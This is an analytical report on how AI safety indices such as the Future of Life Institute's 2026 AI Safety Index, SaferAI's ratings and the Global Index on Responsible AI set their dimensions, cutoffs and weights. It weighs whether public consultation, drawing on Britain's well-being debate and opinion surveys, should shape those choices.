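# Public participation in setting the dimensions, thresholds and weights of AI safety indices

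## How an AI safety index is built and who makes its choices

An AI safety index is a published rating that condenses many observations about AI companies, AI models or countries into a few grades or one score. Regulators, investors and campaigners can use it to judge how carefully a developer or government handles a technology that may do serious harm. Someone has to choose what the index measures, where its pass marks lie and how much each part counts.

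Experts and index staff choose nearly all of the dimensions, thresholds and weights of AI safety indices today. Members of the public could make some of these choices through surveys, open consultations or panels of citizens picked by lottery. It is unclear which choices they should make, or whether their participation would make the indices better or only more acceptable. Few AI safety indices have tried public participation, so much of the evidence comes from indices and priority rules in other fields.

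### The parts of an index and the steps of building one

An index, which statisticians also call a composite indicator, is a single score or grade computed from several separate measurements. An indicator is one of those measurements, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. Indicators on the same aspect of safety form a dimension, which some indices call a domain. A cutoff is the value at which a measurement changes category, for instance from fail to pass or from C to B. A weight is the number that sets how much an indicator or dimension counts in the total. A university transcript has a similar structure, in which marks for separate pieces of work correspond to indicators, courses to dimensions, the pass mark to a cutoff, and credits to weights.

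The standard manual is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a joint product with the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008) wrote it for indices that compare and rank countries in areas such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development. Its ten steps run in this order:

1. Theoretical framework: define the thing to measure and divide it into dimensions.
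2. Data selection: choose indicators that are relevant, sound and available.
3. Imputation: decide how to fill the gaps where data are missing.
4. Multivariate analysis: check how the indicators relate to one another statistically, and whether they fit the dimensions.
5. Normalisation: put measurements in different units on one common scale.
6. Weighting and aggregation: decide how much each part counts, and combine the parts.
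7. Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis: recompute the index under other defensible choices to see which results change.
8. Back to the data: take the score apart again to see what drives a good or bad result.
9. Links to other indicators: compare the index with other measures of related things.
10. Visualisation: present the results clearly and without misleading anyone.

The fifth and sixth steps produce the score. In its commonest form it is a weighted average:

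score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the normalised scores on the n dimensions, and w₁ to wₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. A company that gets 80 out of 100 on testing and 40 on governance has an overall score of 60 if the two have equal weights, and 70 if testing has a weight of 0.75.

An average of this kind allows compensation, meaning a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. With equal weights, the company with 80 and 40 ties with a company that has 60 on both. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, would give the first company about 57 and the second 60. So whoever picks the formula also decides how much good testing can make up for bad governance.

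The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates how 135 countries and jurisdictions govern AI, illustrates several of the steps. Its builders filled most gaps in the country statistics with the average for countries in the same region and income group (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*). They then put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the results level by level into an overall score. The seventh step was a statistical audit that recomputed the ranking under 47 combinations of normalisation, weights and formula. In the subset of variants that the team reports, Norway always ranks first, while China, 42nd in the index, ranges from 40th to 72nd.

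### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

Ratings of AI companies follow the handbook more loosely, because much of their evidence consists of documents and conduct. The running example here is the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and this is the fourth edition of its index since November 2024.

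Institute staff first picked the companies. They combined a public leaderboard of model performance with evidence of continued investment, and required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Nine made the list. Staff also selected 37 indicators, of which 35 came over from the previous edition. The two new ones cover a company's record of major safety incidents and the military use of its AI. The indicators fall into six domains:

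- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders.
- Current Harms (9): results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4): the company's published policy for identifying and managing severe risks.
- Existential Safety (4): plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
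- Governance and Accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (10): disclosure about products, risks and incidents, voluntary commitments, and conduct towards regulators.

Staff then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the survey.

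Seven reviewers graded the evidence. Six are academics (David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng), and the seventh, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, a youth-led organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and assigned each reviewer the domains that matched their expertise, so not everyone graded every domain. Reviewers read the evidence on a domain and gave each company a single letter grade for it. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer might base the Risk Assessment grade mainly on independent testing, while another might give more weight to bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws).

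The institute then averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain to get each x in the formula above, and averaged the six domain scores, which gives every domain a weight of one sixth. The reviewers do the normalisation by judgement, when they turn system cards, survey answers and news reports into a letter grade such as C+.

The calculations use the US grade-point system, in which A+ is 4.3, A 4.0, A− 3.7, B+ 3.3, B 3.0, B− 2.7, C+ 2.3, C 2.0, C− 1.7, D+ 1.3, D 1.0, D− 0.7 and F 0. The table gives the institute's published grades with these values in brackets. The column "Average of printed grades" is a new calculation from the six letter grades in each row.

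| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance and Accountability | Information Sharing | Average of printed grades | Published score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.3) | B− (2.7) | B− (2.7) | D+ (1.3) | B (3.0) | B+ (3.3) | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | D+ (1.3) | C (2.0) | B− (2.7) | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
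| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.3) | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | D (1.0) | C− (1.7) | B− (2.7) | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) | C− (1.7) | F (0) | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F (0) | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.57 | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F (0) | C− (1.7) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | D− (0.7) | D (1.0) | 0.68 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | D− (0.7) | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) | F (0) | D (1.0) | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
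| DeepSeek | F (0) | D− (0.7) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D− (0.7) | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | F (0) | D− (0.7) | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

For all nine companies the published score is higher than the average of the printed letters. The likely reason is that the institute rounds down when it turns a number back into a letter: Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ although it lies much closer to a B−. (OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the table and as a C+ in the report's text, probably for a related reason.)

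The decimals hidden behind the letter grades can change a company's rank. Alibaba Cloud's letter grades equal Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in the sixth, so no choice of weights applied to the letters could rank it below Z.ai. Yet Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher. Any recalculation from the letters is therefore an approximation. It can show how a change of weights affects companies whose scores are far apart, but it cannot determine which of these two ranks higher.

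The reviewers also had to judge what missing evidence meant, where a statistician would impute a value. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F on Governance and Accountability. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at these companies, while others noted that they also had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

### Two indices that choose differently

SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks and assumes that companies will do what those frameworks say. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, each from 0 to 100 percent. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They form four equally weighted dimensions, and within each dimension the SaferAI team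 gave every criterion an explicit weight based on how important it considered the criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

The Global Index on Responsible AI has 38 indicators, 37 of which are divided among five equally weighted dimensions. One dimension is called Trust and Safety, and the others cover inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, and government use of AI in public services. Within each dimension, government policy counts for 60 percent, enabling conditions such as the rule of law for 30, and the engagement of civil society organisations for 10. The last indicator is a penalty for governments that researchers have documented deploying AI systems with unacceptable risks to human rights, such as social scoring. A country loses 4 percent of its score for one case and up to 10 percent for four or more. Two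 cases, for example, reduce a raw score of 60 to 55.8. Adeleke and colleagues added the penalty as a limit on compensation, so that strong results elsewhere could not offset such a failure. The limit is mild, since a country can lose at most a tenth of its score.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) states that the index team made the final decisions on the method. International experts gave feedback and guidance, the team consulted partner organisations and its own network of researchers, and an advisory committee of scientists reviewed the revisions.

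| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | Nine companies | Safety frameworks of twelve companies | 135 countries and jurisdictions |
| Measured items | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria in four dimensions | 38 indicators: 37 in five dimensions, one as a penalty |
| Weights | Equal across domains; at each reviewer's discretion within them | Equal across dimensions; explicit for every criterion | Equal across dimensions; 60, 10 and 30 percent within them |
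| Who set indicators and weights | Institute staff and seven reviewers | SaferAI's researchers | The index team, after consulting experts and partners |
| Part of the general public | An email address for suggestions | None in the described method | None; civil society organisations are among the things it measures |

Indices that make different choices can rank the same companies in opposite orders. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute built its Safety Frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators but left the scoring to its own reviewers, who gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Part of the difference may come from timing, since both companies revised their frameworks. But Stelling and colleagues, who had already noticed that their ranking differed from others, explain that they counted only what a framework commits a company to and marked down discretionary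 wording, which Google DeepMind's framework uses more often. A rater who cares more about a company's research record than about how firm its promises are would have a defensible reason to rank the two the other way.

### Where evidence stops and value judgement begins

Evidence can settle many of the questions in an index. For example, the Future of Life Institute established that none of the nine companies ran human uplift trials (controlled experiments on whether an AI system makes people more able to cause harm) on its flagship model, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Someone who disputes either finding can point to a document. But no document can settle how much the missing trials should count against the published policy.

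An index has weights even if no one has argued for them. Suppose a reviewer gave equal weight to all indicators within a domain. The three indicators on whistleblowing share their domain with only one other, so they would make up 12.5 percent of a company's total. The three on outside scrutiny of models (independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties) share their domain with three others, so they would make up 8.3 percent. Whistleblower protection would then count one and a half times as much as outside scrutiny because of how staff sorted the indicators into domains, not because of any finding about what keeps people safe.

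One can object that a criterion's importance is a matter of fact. If researchers knew how much testing and whistleblower protection each reduce the chance of a disaster, they could derive the weights from those numbers and would have no reason to ask anyone's opinion. The objection has some merit. Stelling and colleagues justify their weights by each criterion's importance for effective risk management, which is at least partly a claim about cause and effect, and specialists are better placed than others to judge it.

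The objection faces two difficulties. One, arguably the less serious, is that the numbers do not exist.

Nobody has measured how many disasters a whistleblower policy prevents, so the weight an expert gives it is an informed guess. Even perfect data would not settle the weights, because the index adds up different kinds of harm. Current Harms covers issues such as privacy and chatbots linked to self-harm, while Existential Safety covers a possible loss of control over future systems. Giving each domain one sixth of the total implies a judgment about how present injuries compare with uncertain catastrophes, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts.

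Choosing indicators also involves value judgements. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Whether readers see endorsement as a sign of responsibility will depend on whether they think such a prohibition is wise.

Even with statistical analysis, index developers have to make choices. The audit of the Global Index on Responsible AI found that the indicator on fairness and non-discrimination was somewhat redundant (its correlation with its dimension was 0.93) and could have been given a lower weight. The team kept equal weights because they were simpler and easier to communicate. Adeleke and colleagues attribute their modelling choices to "expert opinion, common practice, statistical analysis, or simplicity".

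### Three tests of legitimacy

If some of the choices are value judgements, it matters who makes them and how. Legitimacy here means the reasons that the people affected by a choice have to accept it. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy (who had a say), throughput legitimacy (how fair the procedure was) and output legitimacy (how good the result is).

On the first test, all three indices have a narrow base, because staff and invited specialists made the decisions and the people who would bear the harms had no direct part. Revanur, who sits on the institute's panel, speaks for a youth movement, but one advocate can't stand in for a sample of the public, and nobody outside the institute chose her. The companies had a limited say, since five of them supplied evidence about themselves.

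The indices differ more in procedural fairness, which means equal treatment, freedom from conflicts of interest, and reasons that outsiders can check. The Future of Life Institute applied the same search rules to every company and publishes its grading sheets and the survey answers, but keeps individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may shield reviewers from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how far a single reviewer moved a result, or which indicators that reviewer thought decisive. SaferAI publishes a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each company on each criterion, 780 pairs in all. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The team behind the Global Index on Responsible AI has released its data and scoring script, so anyone can try other weights.

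The third test is the hardest to apply because there is no independent measure of AI safety to check a score against. One can still ask whether the evidence is accurate, whether the index covers what matters, and whether the ranking survives small changes of method. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies report, and that it probably understates the harm by relying on benchmarks and documented incidents.

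The tests can conflict. The case for leaving everything to specialists rests on the third test, because reading a company's account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities takes training, and a grader who misreads it will produce a worse index, however fairly they were chosen. The case for a public role rests mainly on the first test, and is strongest for choices about whose harms count most and weakest for choices about how good a company's testing was. Much therefore depends on whether a choice can be split so that specialists report what a company does and others decide how much it matters.

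### Informing, consulting and handing over a decision

"Public participation" can give people very different amounts of power. The International Association for Public Participation, a body of practitioners, ranks it on a scale of five levels. At the lowest level, "inform", an organisation gives people balanced information about a decision. Under "consult", it asks for their feedback but still makes the decision itself. Under "involve", it works with them throughout so that their concerns shape the options, and under "collaborate", it develops the options and the preferred solution with them. At the highest level, "empower", the public decides, and the organisation promises, "We will implement what you decide."

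Governments have mostly used the consulting level for AI, with poor results. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) applied the scale to three official calls for comment on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, in each country far less than one percent of the population. In Colombia, 57.5 percent of the responses came from academia. None of the governments publicised its call widely, and Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did not respond to what the few participants told them. Open consultations like these mainly attract people who already follow policy, and the organiser can ignore what they say.

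The levels apply fairly directly to an index. A publisher informs the public when it publishes its weights and explains them. It consults when it circulates draft weights, collects objections and then decides itself. It hands over the decision when it commits in advance to publish the score using whatever weights a survey or citizen panel produces. The institute's invitation to email suggestions is the weakest form of consulting, because the institute makes no promise about what it will do with them. A publisher could also use different levels for different choices, for example by leaving the indicators to specialists, consulting on the cutoffs and handing over the weights.

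## Choosing the dimensions

Whoever chooses an index's dimensions makes a large decision before any weights are debated, because only dimensions on the list can receive a weight. Builders can derive the list from a theory, a standard or a law, group indicators by how strongly they correlate, or ask people what to include. AI indices mostly derive their dimensions, with advice from specialists. The best-documented case of public participation is outside AI, in British statistics on well-being.

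### Lists derived from theory, standards and law

SaferAI's four dimensions are based on the steps of risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Engineers look for everything that could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each failure would be, compare that risk with the level they will tolerate, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is within that limit. A named person in a specific role is accountable for the whole process.

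SaferAI turned each stage into a dimension and adapted it for AI companies. Under risk identification, raters check whether a company searches broadly for dangers, for instance by having people attack its models and by working through different ways to misuse them. Under risk analysis and evaluation, they check whether the company has turned a general statement about tolerable risk into measurable thresholds that trigger a set response. Risk treatment covers containment, safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers responsibility for the risk and independent oversight.

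Every entry on a list built like this has a reason, and gaps are easy to spot. Without thresholds, for example, nobody can tell when safeguards are strong enough. But all four dimensions concern procedure, so a company could score well on them while its chatbot was harming teenagers. The Future of Life Institute uses the same four headings as the indicators for one of its six domains. The theory can therefore determine what belongs to good risk management, but not whether safety consists of anything else.

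The Global Index on Responsible AI starts from a human rights standard, UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and a review of other governance frameworks. Adeleke and colleagues include a table matching the Recommendation's principles and policy areas to their indicators. Two policy areas, health and international development, have no matching indicator, which shows that the team had to select what to measure even when starting from an agreed international text.

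Convenience influenced the selection too. The first edition measured what universities, companies and civil society organisations did about responsible AI. The second counts only civil society organisations, partly because of their role in holding governments to account and partly to save the researchers in each country some work. The people whom the team consulted about such revisions all worked in the field already. (The team now also assesses how governments consult when they write AI policy, a test that its own list of dimensions would not obviously pass.)

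The Future of Life Institute also relates its domains to existing rules, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a voluntary reporting scheme. Existential Safety is the exception. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address companies' strategies for existential risk, but it highlights the topic because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. This is a respectable reason, since laws lag behind technology and an index limited to what regulators already require could not alert them to risks they had missed. However, the domain therefore rests on the authority of a group of experts, and other experts rank the danger much lower.

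Removing the Existential Safety domain and averaging the other five printed letter grades barely changes the published order of the nine companies. Only Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai swap places, and those two are too close to separate using letter grades. Removing the domain does change the grades, however. Anthropic's average rises from 2.55 to 2.80, which would make it a B− instead of a C+. One of the institute's main conclusions in 2026, that no company scored above a C+, therefore depends on including Existential Safety.

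A publisher that campaigns can also bring its own positions into the list. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts the institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development among the landmark attempts to warn the public. The institute's index has one indicator for endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and another for answering the institute's own survey, both in the Information Sharing domain. Answering a survey is at least a form of disclosure, but a prohibition is a policy position that a company could reject while being entirely open about its risks. If a reviewer gave the domain's ten indicators equal weight, these two would make up about 3 percent of the total, too little to explain the gaps between the leading companies. They are more likely to damage trust in the index, because they give a company with a bad grade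 an easy excuse to ignore the rest. Publishing the score with and without such indicators would remove that excuse.

### Practices that companies keep to themselves

There may be theoretical reasons to include a dimension that nobody outside the companies can observe. The Future of Life Institute would like to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft. Companies rarely disclose this, so the institute looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, which is a different matter. It also acknowledges that its method may undervalue safety culture. Companies don't help choose the indicators, but they can keep a practice off the list by not disclosing it.

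The AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI producers on how far affected people can influence their systems, deals with the problem more openly. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) gives credit only for practices that leave a public, dated record, and then calculates the score in three ways: counting unknown indicators as zero, leaving them out of the average, and giving them full marks. If a group has ten indicators and evidence exists for four, which together earn 2 points, the three scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The range is wider when more evidence is missing, and it is usually wide. In the pilot, the median producer had evidence for about 18 percent of the indicators, and OpenAI, with the most, had about 40 percent. Mushkani admits that a producer could game the index by publishing documents that nobody inside the organization follows.

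### What correlations can show about a missing dimension

Statistical grouping seems to avoid the need for all this judgement. An analyst measures how strongly each pair of indicators is correlated across companies or countries, and treats each cluster of correlated indicators as a dimension. (The usual technique, principal component analysis, is also covered under weights.) This can reveal an indicator placed in the wrong dimension, or a cluster within a dimension that should be separate.

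The technique cannot reveal a subject that nobody measured. Before 2026 the Future of Life Institute's index had no indicator on military use, and no pattern among the other 35 indicators could have revealed the gap. The number of questions on each subject also affects the groups. Trippenbach and colleagues, who used the technique to sort survey respondents, point out that asking five times as many questions about civic engagement as about AI's economic impact would give civic engagement more influence over the groups. They correct for this statistically, but the correction cannot make up for missing questions.

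A high correlation between two dimensions does not show that they are the same and can be merged. Across the nine companies in the 2026 index, the printed grades for Risk Assessment and Existential Safety have a correlation of about 0.9. Risk Assessment covers tests of today's models, while Existential Safety covers plans for controlling much more capable ones, and a company could start neglecting one without neglecting the other. Nine companies are also far too few for a stable estimate of the correlation.

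### The British debate on well-being

In November 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, invited the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to develop measures of national well-being for use alongside economic ones such as gross domestic product. ONS began by asking the public "What matters to you?" and kept the debate open until 15 April 2011.

ONS's *Measuring what matters* (2011) reports a total of around 34,000 contributions, including more than 7,900 completed questionnaires, over 50 of them from organisations. People could also comment on a website, call a phone line or fill in a prepaid postcard, and staff ran a two-week discussion on Netmums, a forum for parents. ONS held 175 events with about 7,250 people, among them schoolchildren, hospital patients, religious groups and people in sheltered housing. These events reached people who would probably never have answered a government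 consultation. But most participants chose to take part, and ONS said the debate was "not a statistical exercise" and need not represent the population.

Respondents to the questionnaire picked their answers from a list. The five most common choices were health, connections with friends and family, connections with a spouse or partner, job satisfaction and economic security, and the condition of the environment. When a separate question asked which of these things national measures should reflect, education and training replaced connections with a spouse or partner in the top five. People evidently distinguish between what matters to them and what they want the state to measure, and anyone consulting on an index has to ask what people want measured.

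The free-text answers and the events gave a different picture. Belief and religion, especially Christianity, came up much more often than ONS had expected. Many people also mentioned fairness, community spirit and trustworthy politicians. Most comments on the environment were about good local green spaces, whereas the ready-made answer was "present and future conditions of the environment". Someone who ticked that box because they valued a local park would have appeared to be worried about the climate. Straight Statistics' *Question marks over the Government's happiness agenda* also criticised the form because some questions called for a personal opinion, while others, such as how best to give a picture of national well-being, seemed to need an analyst.

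ONS staff then drew up a framework of ten domains, using the responses, academic literature, an OECD compendium of indicators and the report of an international commission on measuring social progress. On 31 October 2011 they opened a second consultation, on the proposed domains and headline indicators, and on 24 July 2012 they published a revised set, according to a notice on WiredGov, a site that carries government announcements. The consultation drew 1,800 responses, as reported in Research Live's *ONS publishes first data from wellbeing survey*.

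Participants in this second round responded to a proposed list of domains, and the domains stayed largely the same. Research Live (2011) reported that the proposal covered relationships, health, work and leisure, where people live, personal finances, education and skills, governance, the economy and the natural environment, alongside people's satisfaction with their lives. These are essentially the ten domains that ONS still credited to the 34,000 responses in its *Review of the Measures of National Well-being* (2022). Individual measures were easier to change. ONS added one on satisfaction with leisure time, but Hilary Jennings, who had campaigned for the arts, complained in ArtsProfessional that creativity and culture were still missing, even though participants in the original debate had raised cultural and creative activities.

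Respondents to a consultation on a technical draft also tend to be organised groups. Albanese (2012), in *Response*, made the case for housing on behalf of the housing charity Shelter, using a regression analysis in which housing factors accounted for 9.7 percent of the explained variation in life satisfaction. Few private individuals could have made such a useful contribution. When a theme comes up often in an open consultation, the organiser can't tell from the count whether many people care about it or a few groups have mobilised. This applies to religion, housing and the arts in the British debate.

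A government blog post, *Wellbeing measuring what matters* (2014), assured readers that policy makers and statisticians had not dreamed up the framework. The relationships domain gives this claim some support. In a passage that EcoArtScotland reproduced, ONS gave the many responses about relationships as a reason for including it. But the domain for individual well-being was to contain only the headline measures from ONS's own new survey questions, and religion got no domain despite the unexpected number of comments about it. A critic writing in Queen Mary University of London's *Is there more to well being than economics* (2011) objected that staff had to judge which opinions were worth noting, and that ONS would not release the responses for others to check.

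ONS observed that the themes matched current research on well-being. This is reassuring about the list, but it is unclear whether the debate influenced it, because experts working alone might have written much the same one. An AI index could avoid this uncertainty by publishing its draft dimensions before consulting and the anonymised answers afterwards. Readers could then see what had changed and what staff had left out.

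### Turning answers into themes

Coding, the step of sorting free-text answers into categories to identify themes, involves more discretion than the word suggests. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 4,260 AI researchers completed in June and July 2024. Of these, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first tried topic-modelling software but found it unhelpful. One member then sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and applied them to all the answers, with up to three categories for each.

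Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk got 3.4 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to speculative, long-term dangers.

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team divided the answers into categories. "Alignment and control", the worry that AI will not do what people want, is a separate category (4.0 percent), as are advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these could total as much as 12 percent, more than any single category on the list. The true figure is probably lower, since answers can overlap and some have little to do with losing control. But the team did combine four categories about the use of AI into a cluster of nearly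 25 percent. Someone turning these answers into the dimensions of an index could defend putting loss of control near the top or leaving it out.

### What researchers and the public worry about

O'Donovan and colleagues also compared the researchers with the British public, using questions from a 2023 ONS survey. Only 9 percent of the researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 28 percent of the public. But when given a list of negative effects, both groups most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, and the public's was worse customer service.

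Consulting the public would be less urgent if experts and lay people chose the same dimensions, but the evidence that they would is weak. Both groups picked from a ready-made list, which the British debate suggests can hide differences. The comparison is also between researchers in 92 countries and the public in only one. The response rate among researchers was 7.6 percent, and they answered in mid-2024, before many of the incidents that reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index could consider.

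Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, then showed each person 15 sets of four and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, with weapons of mass destruction some way behind. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

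Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people for AI regulation. Their test was meant to find messages that would make someone sign a petition or contact a representative, not to rank the public's concerns about AI. A person may think extinction the worst possible outcome and still find a message about it unconvincing or too remote to act on. Loss of control was the weakest theme in this test, but it looks like a leading worry in polls that simply ask about concern. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several in which around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about jobs.

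A single phrase can also affect the result for a whole theme. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did badly enough to lower the theme's overall result. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

The questions in both studies are not quite suited to designing an index. They identify a person's greatest worry or the message most likely to move them, but an index might have six dimensions, and a risk can deserve one without being many people's first concern. A better question, modeled on the second question on the British form, would ask which of the listed items a rating of AI companies should cover, with room to add others.

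The answers might still be awkward for the publishers of AI safety indices. Jobs were the strongest theme in the American test, but they are not among the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators or SaferAI's four dimensions. The Global Index on Responsible AI, by contrast, has a whole dimension for labour and skills. The institute could reasonably reply that unemployment isn't a safety problem, or that no single company causes it. But whether "safety" includes a livelihood depends on how the word is defined, and machine learning experts have no special claim to decide that.

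### When the list changes

Publishers revise their indicators between editions, and a small addition can change what a domain measures. Until 2026 the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain had seven indicators, four of them safety benchmarks, so its grade largely reflected how models performed on tests. A new indicator on major safety incidents covers lawsuits over deaths and self-harm, along with the company's response. Another new indicator covers what a company supplies to armed forces and the policies that govern it. The institute still describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", but the military indicator doesn't fit that description.

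A lower grade for Current Harms could now reflect worse models, a worse company record, or the reviewers' disapproval of the company's customers. Reviewers also applied the new standard unevenly. According to the institute, they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, which had kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defence partnerships.

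Other experts define the scope differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference's assessment of how ready 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, excludes military applications as outside its research focus, though it calls them an important part of the subject. Yi Zeng, who co-led that work, also sits on the Future of Life Institute's review panel, and has thus worked with both definitions of what an AI safety assessment should cover.

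Changing an index's dimensions makes it risky to compare scores over time. Adeleke and colleagues, who went from three dimensions to five, tell readers to compare only matching pieces of evidence between editions, not countries' overall scores. The Future of Life Institute changed its dimensions much less, and prints an arrow beside a company's grade if the grade has risen or fallen since the previous edition.

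Revision is also the easiest stage for a publisher to involve outsiders, because people find it easier to object to an existing list than to compose one. Under Mushkani's procedure for the AI Pluralism Index, anyone can propose a change to the indicators. After a period of public comment, a council with members from research, civil society, industry, labour and policy decides and records its decision. This is still consultation, since the council has the last word. Proposals also go through a public code repository, which will mostly attract people who are used to working with one. Mushkani reports no change to the indicators made this way so far.

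## Setting cutoffs for grades and acceptable risk

Once an index has its dimensions and indicators, someone has to set three kinds of cutoffs. A credit cutoff is what a company must do to earn credit on an indicator. A grade boundary is the score that separates one letter grade from the next. A risk threshold is the probability and severity of harm above which the index expects a company to do more, such as adding safeguards or delaying a release.

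Lay people have helped to set cutoffs in school testing and poverty research, so the methods for involving them come from those fields. On AI, researchers have asked experts who should set thresholds and asked the public how much risk it would accept. But staff and specialists still choose the cutoffs in the indices described so far.

### What earns credit

To grade a company on whether outsiders test its models before release, a rater has to decide whether the testing counts if the company paid the testers, and whether it counts if the company's own staff had already been using the model widely. Both questions arose in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company disclosed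 how the timing of its external testing related to internal use. OpenAI would lose credit for late testing under a strict cutoff, but might gain credit for disclosing it under a lenient one.

The bottom of the scale needs a cutoff too. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework. They still got some credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference".

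The index calls for companies to have risk thresholds but does not set one. Its reviewers complained that companies' thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones" but did not propose a number. A company could satisfy the wording of that advice by promising to halt at a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe or at one in a million.

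### Letter grades and rounding

The institute does not state its rounding rule, but all nine grades in its table fit rounding down, where a company gets a letter only if its score reaches that letter's full value. The last column of the table is a new calculation that rounds each published score to the nearest letter's value instead.

| Company | Published score | Published grade | Grade with rounding to the nearest value |
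|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would rise and the rest would stay the same. Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B− and xAI is 0.05 short of a D−. DeepSeek's 0.47 is closer to a D− (0.7) than to an F (0). Mistral would be the only company left with an F, because its score is just below 0.35, the midpoint between those two grades.

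The institute also appears to round down within domains. If it had rounded each of Meta's domain scores to the nearest grade, the highest possible scores for Meta's six letter grades would be 1.5, 0.85, 1.85, 0.35, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1.26. Meta's published score is 1.32, so at least one domain score must have been closer to the next letter up than to the one it received.

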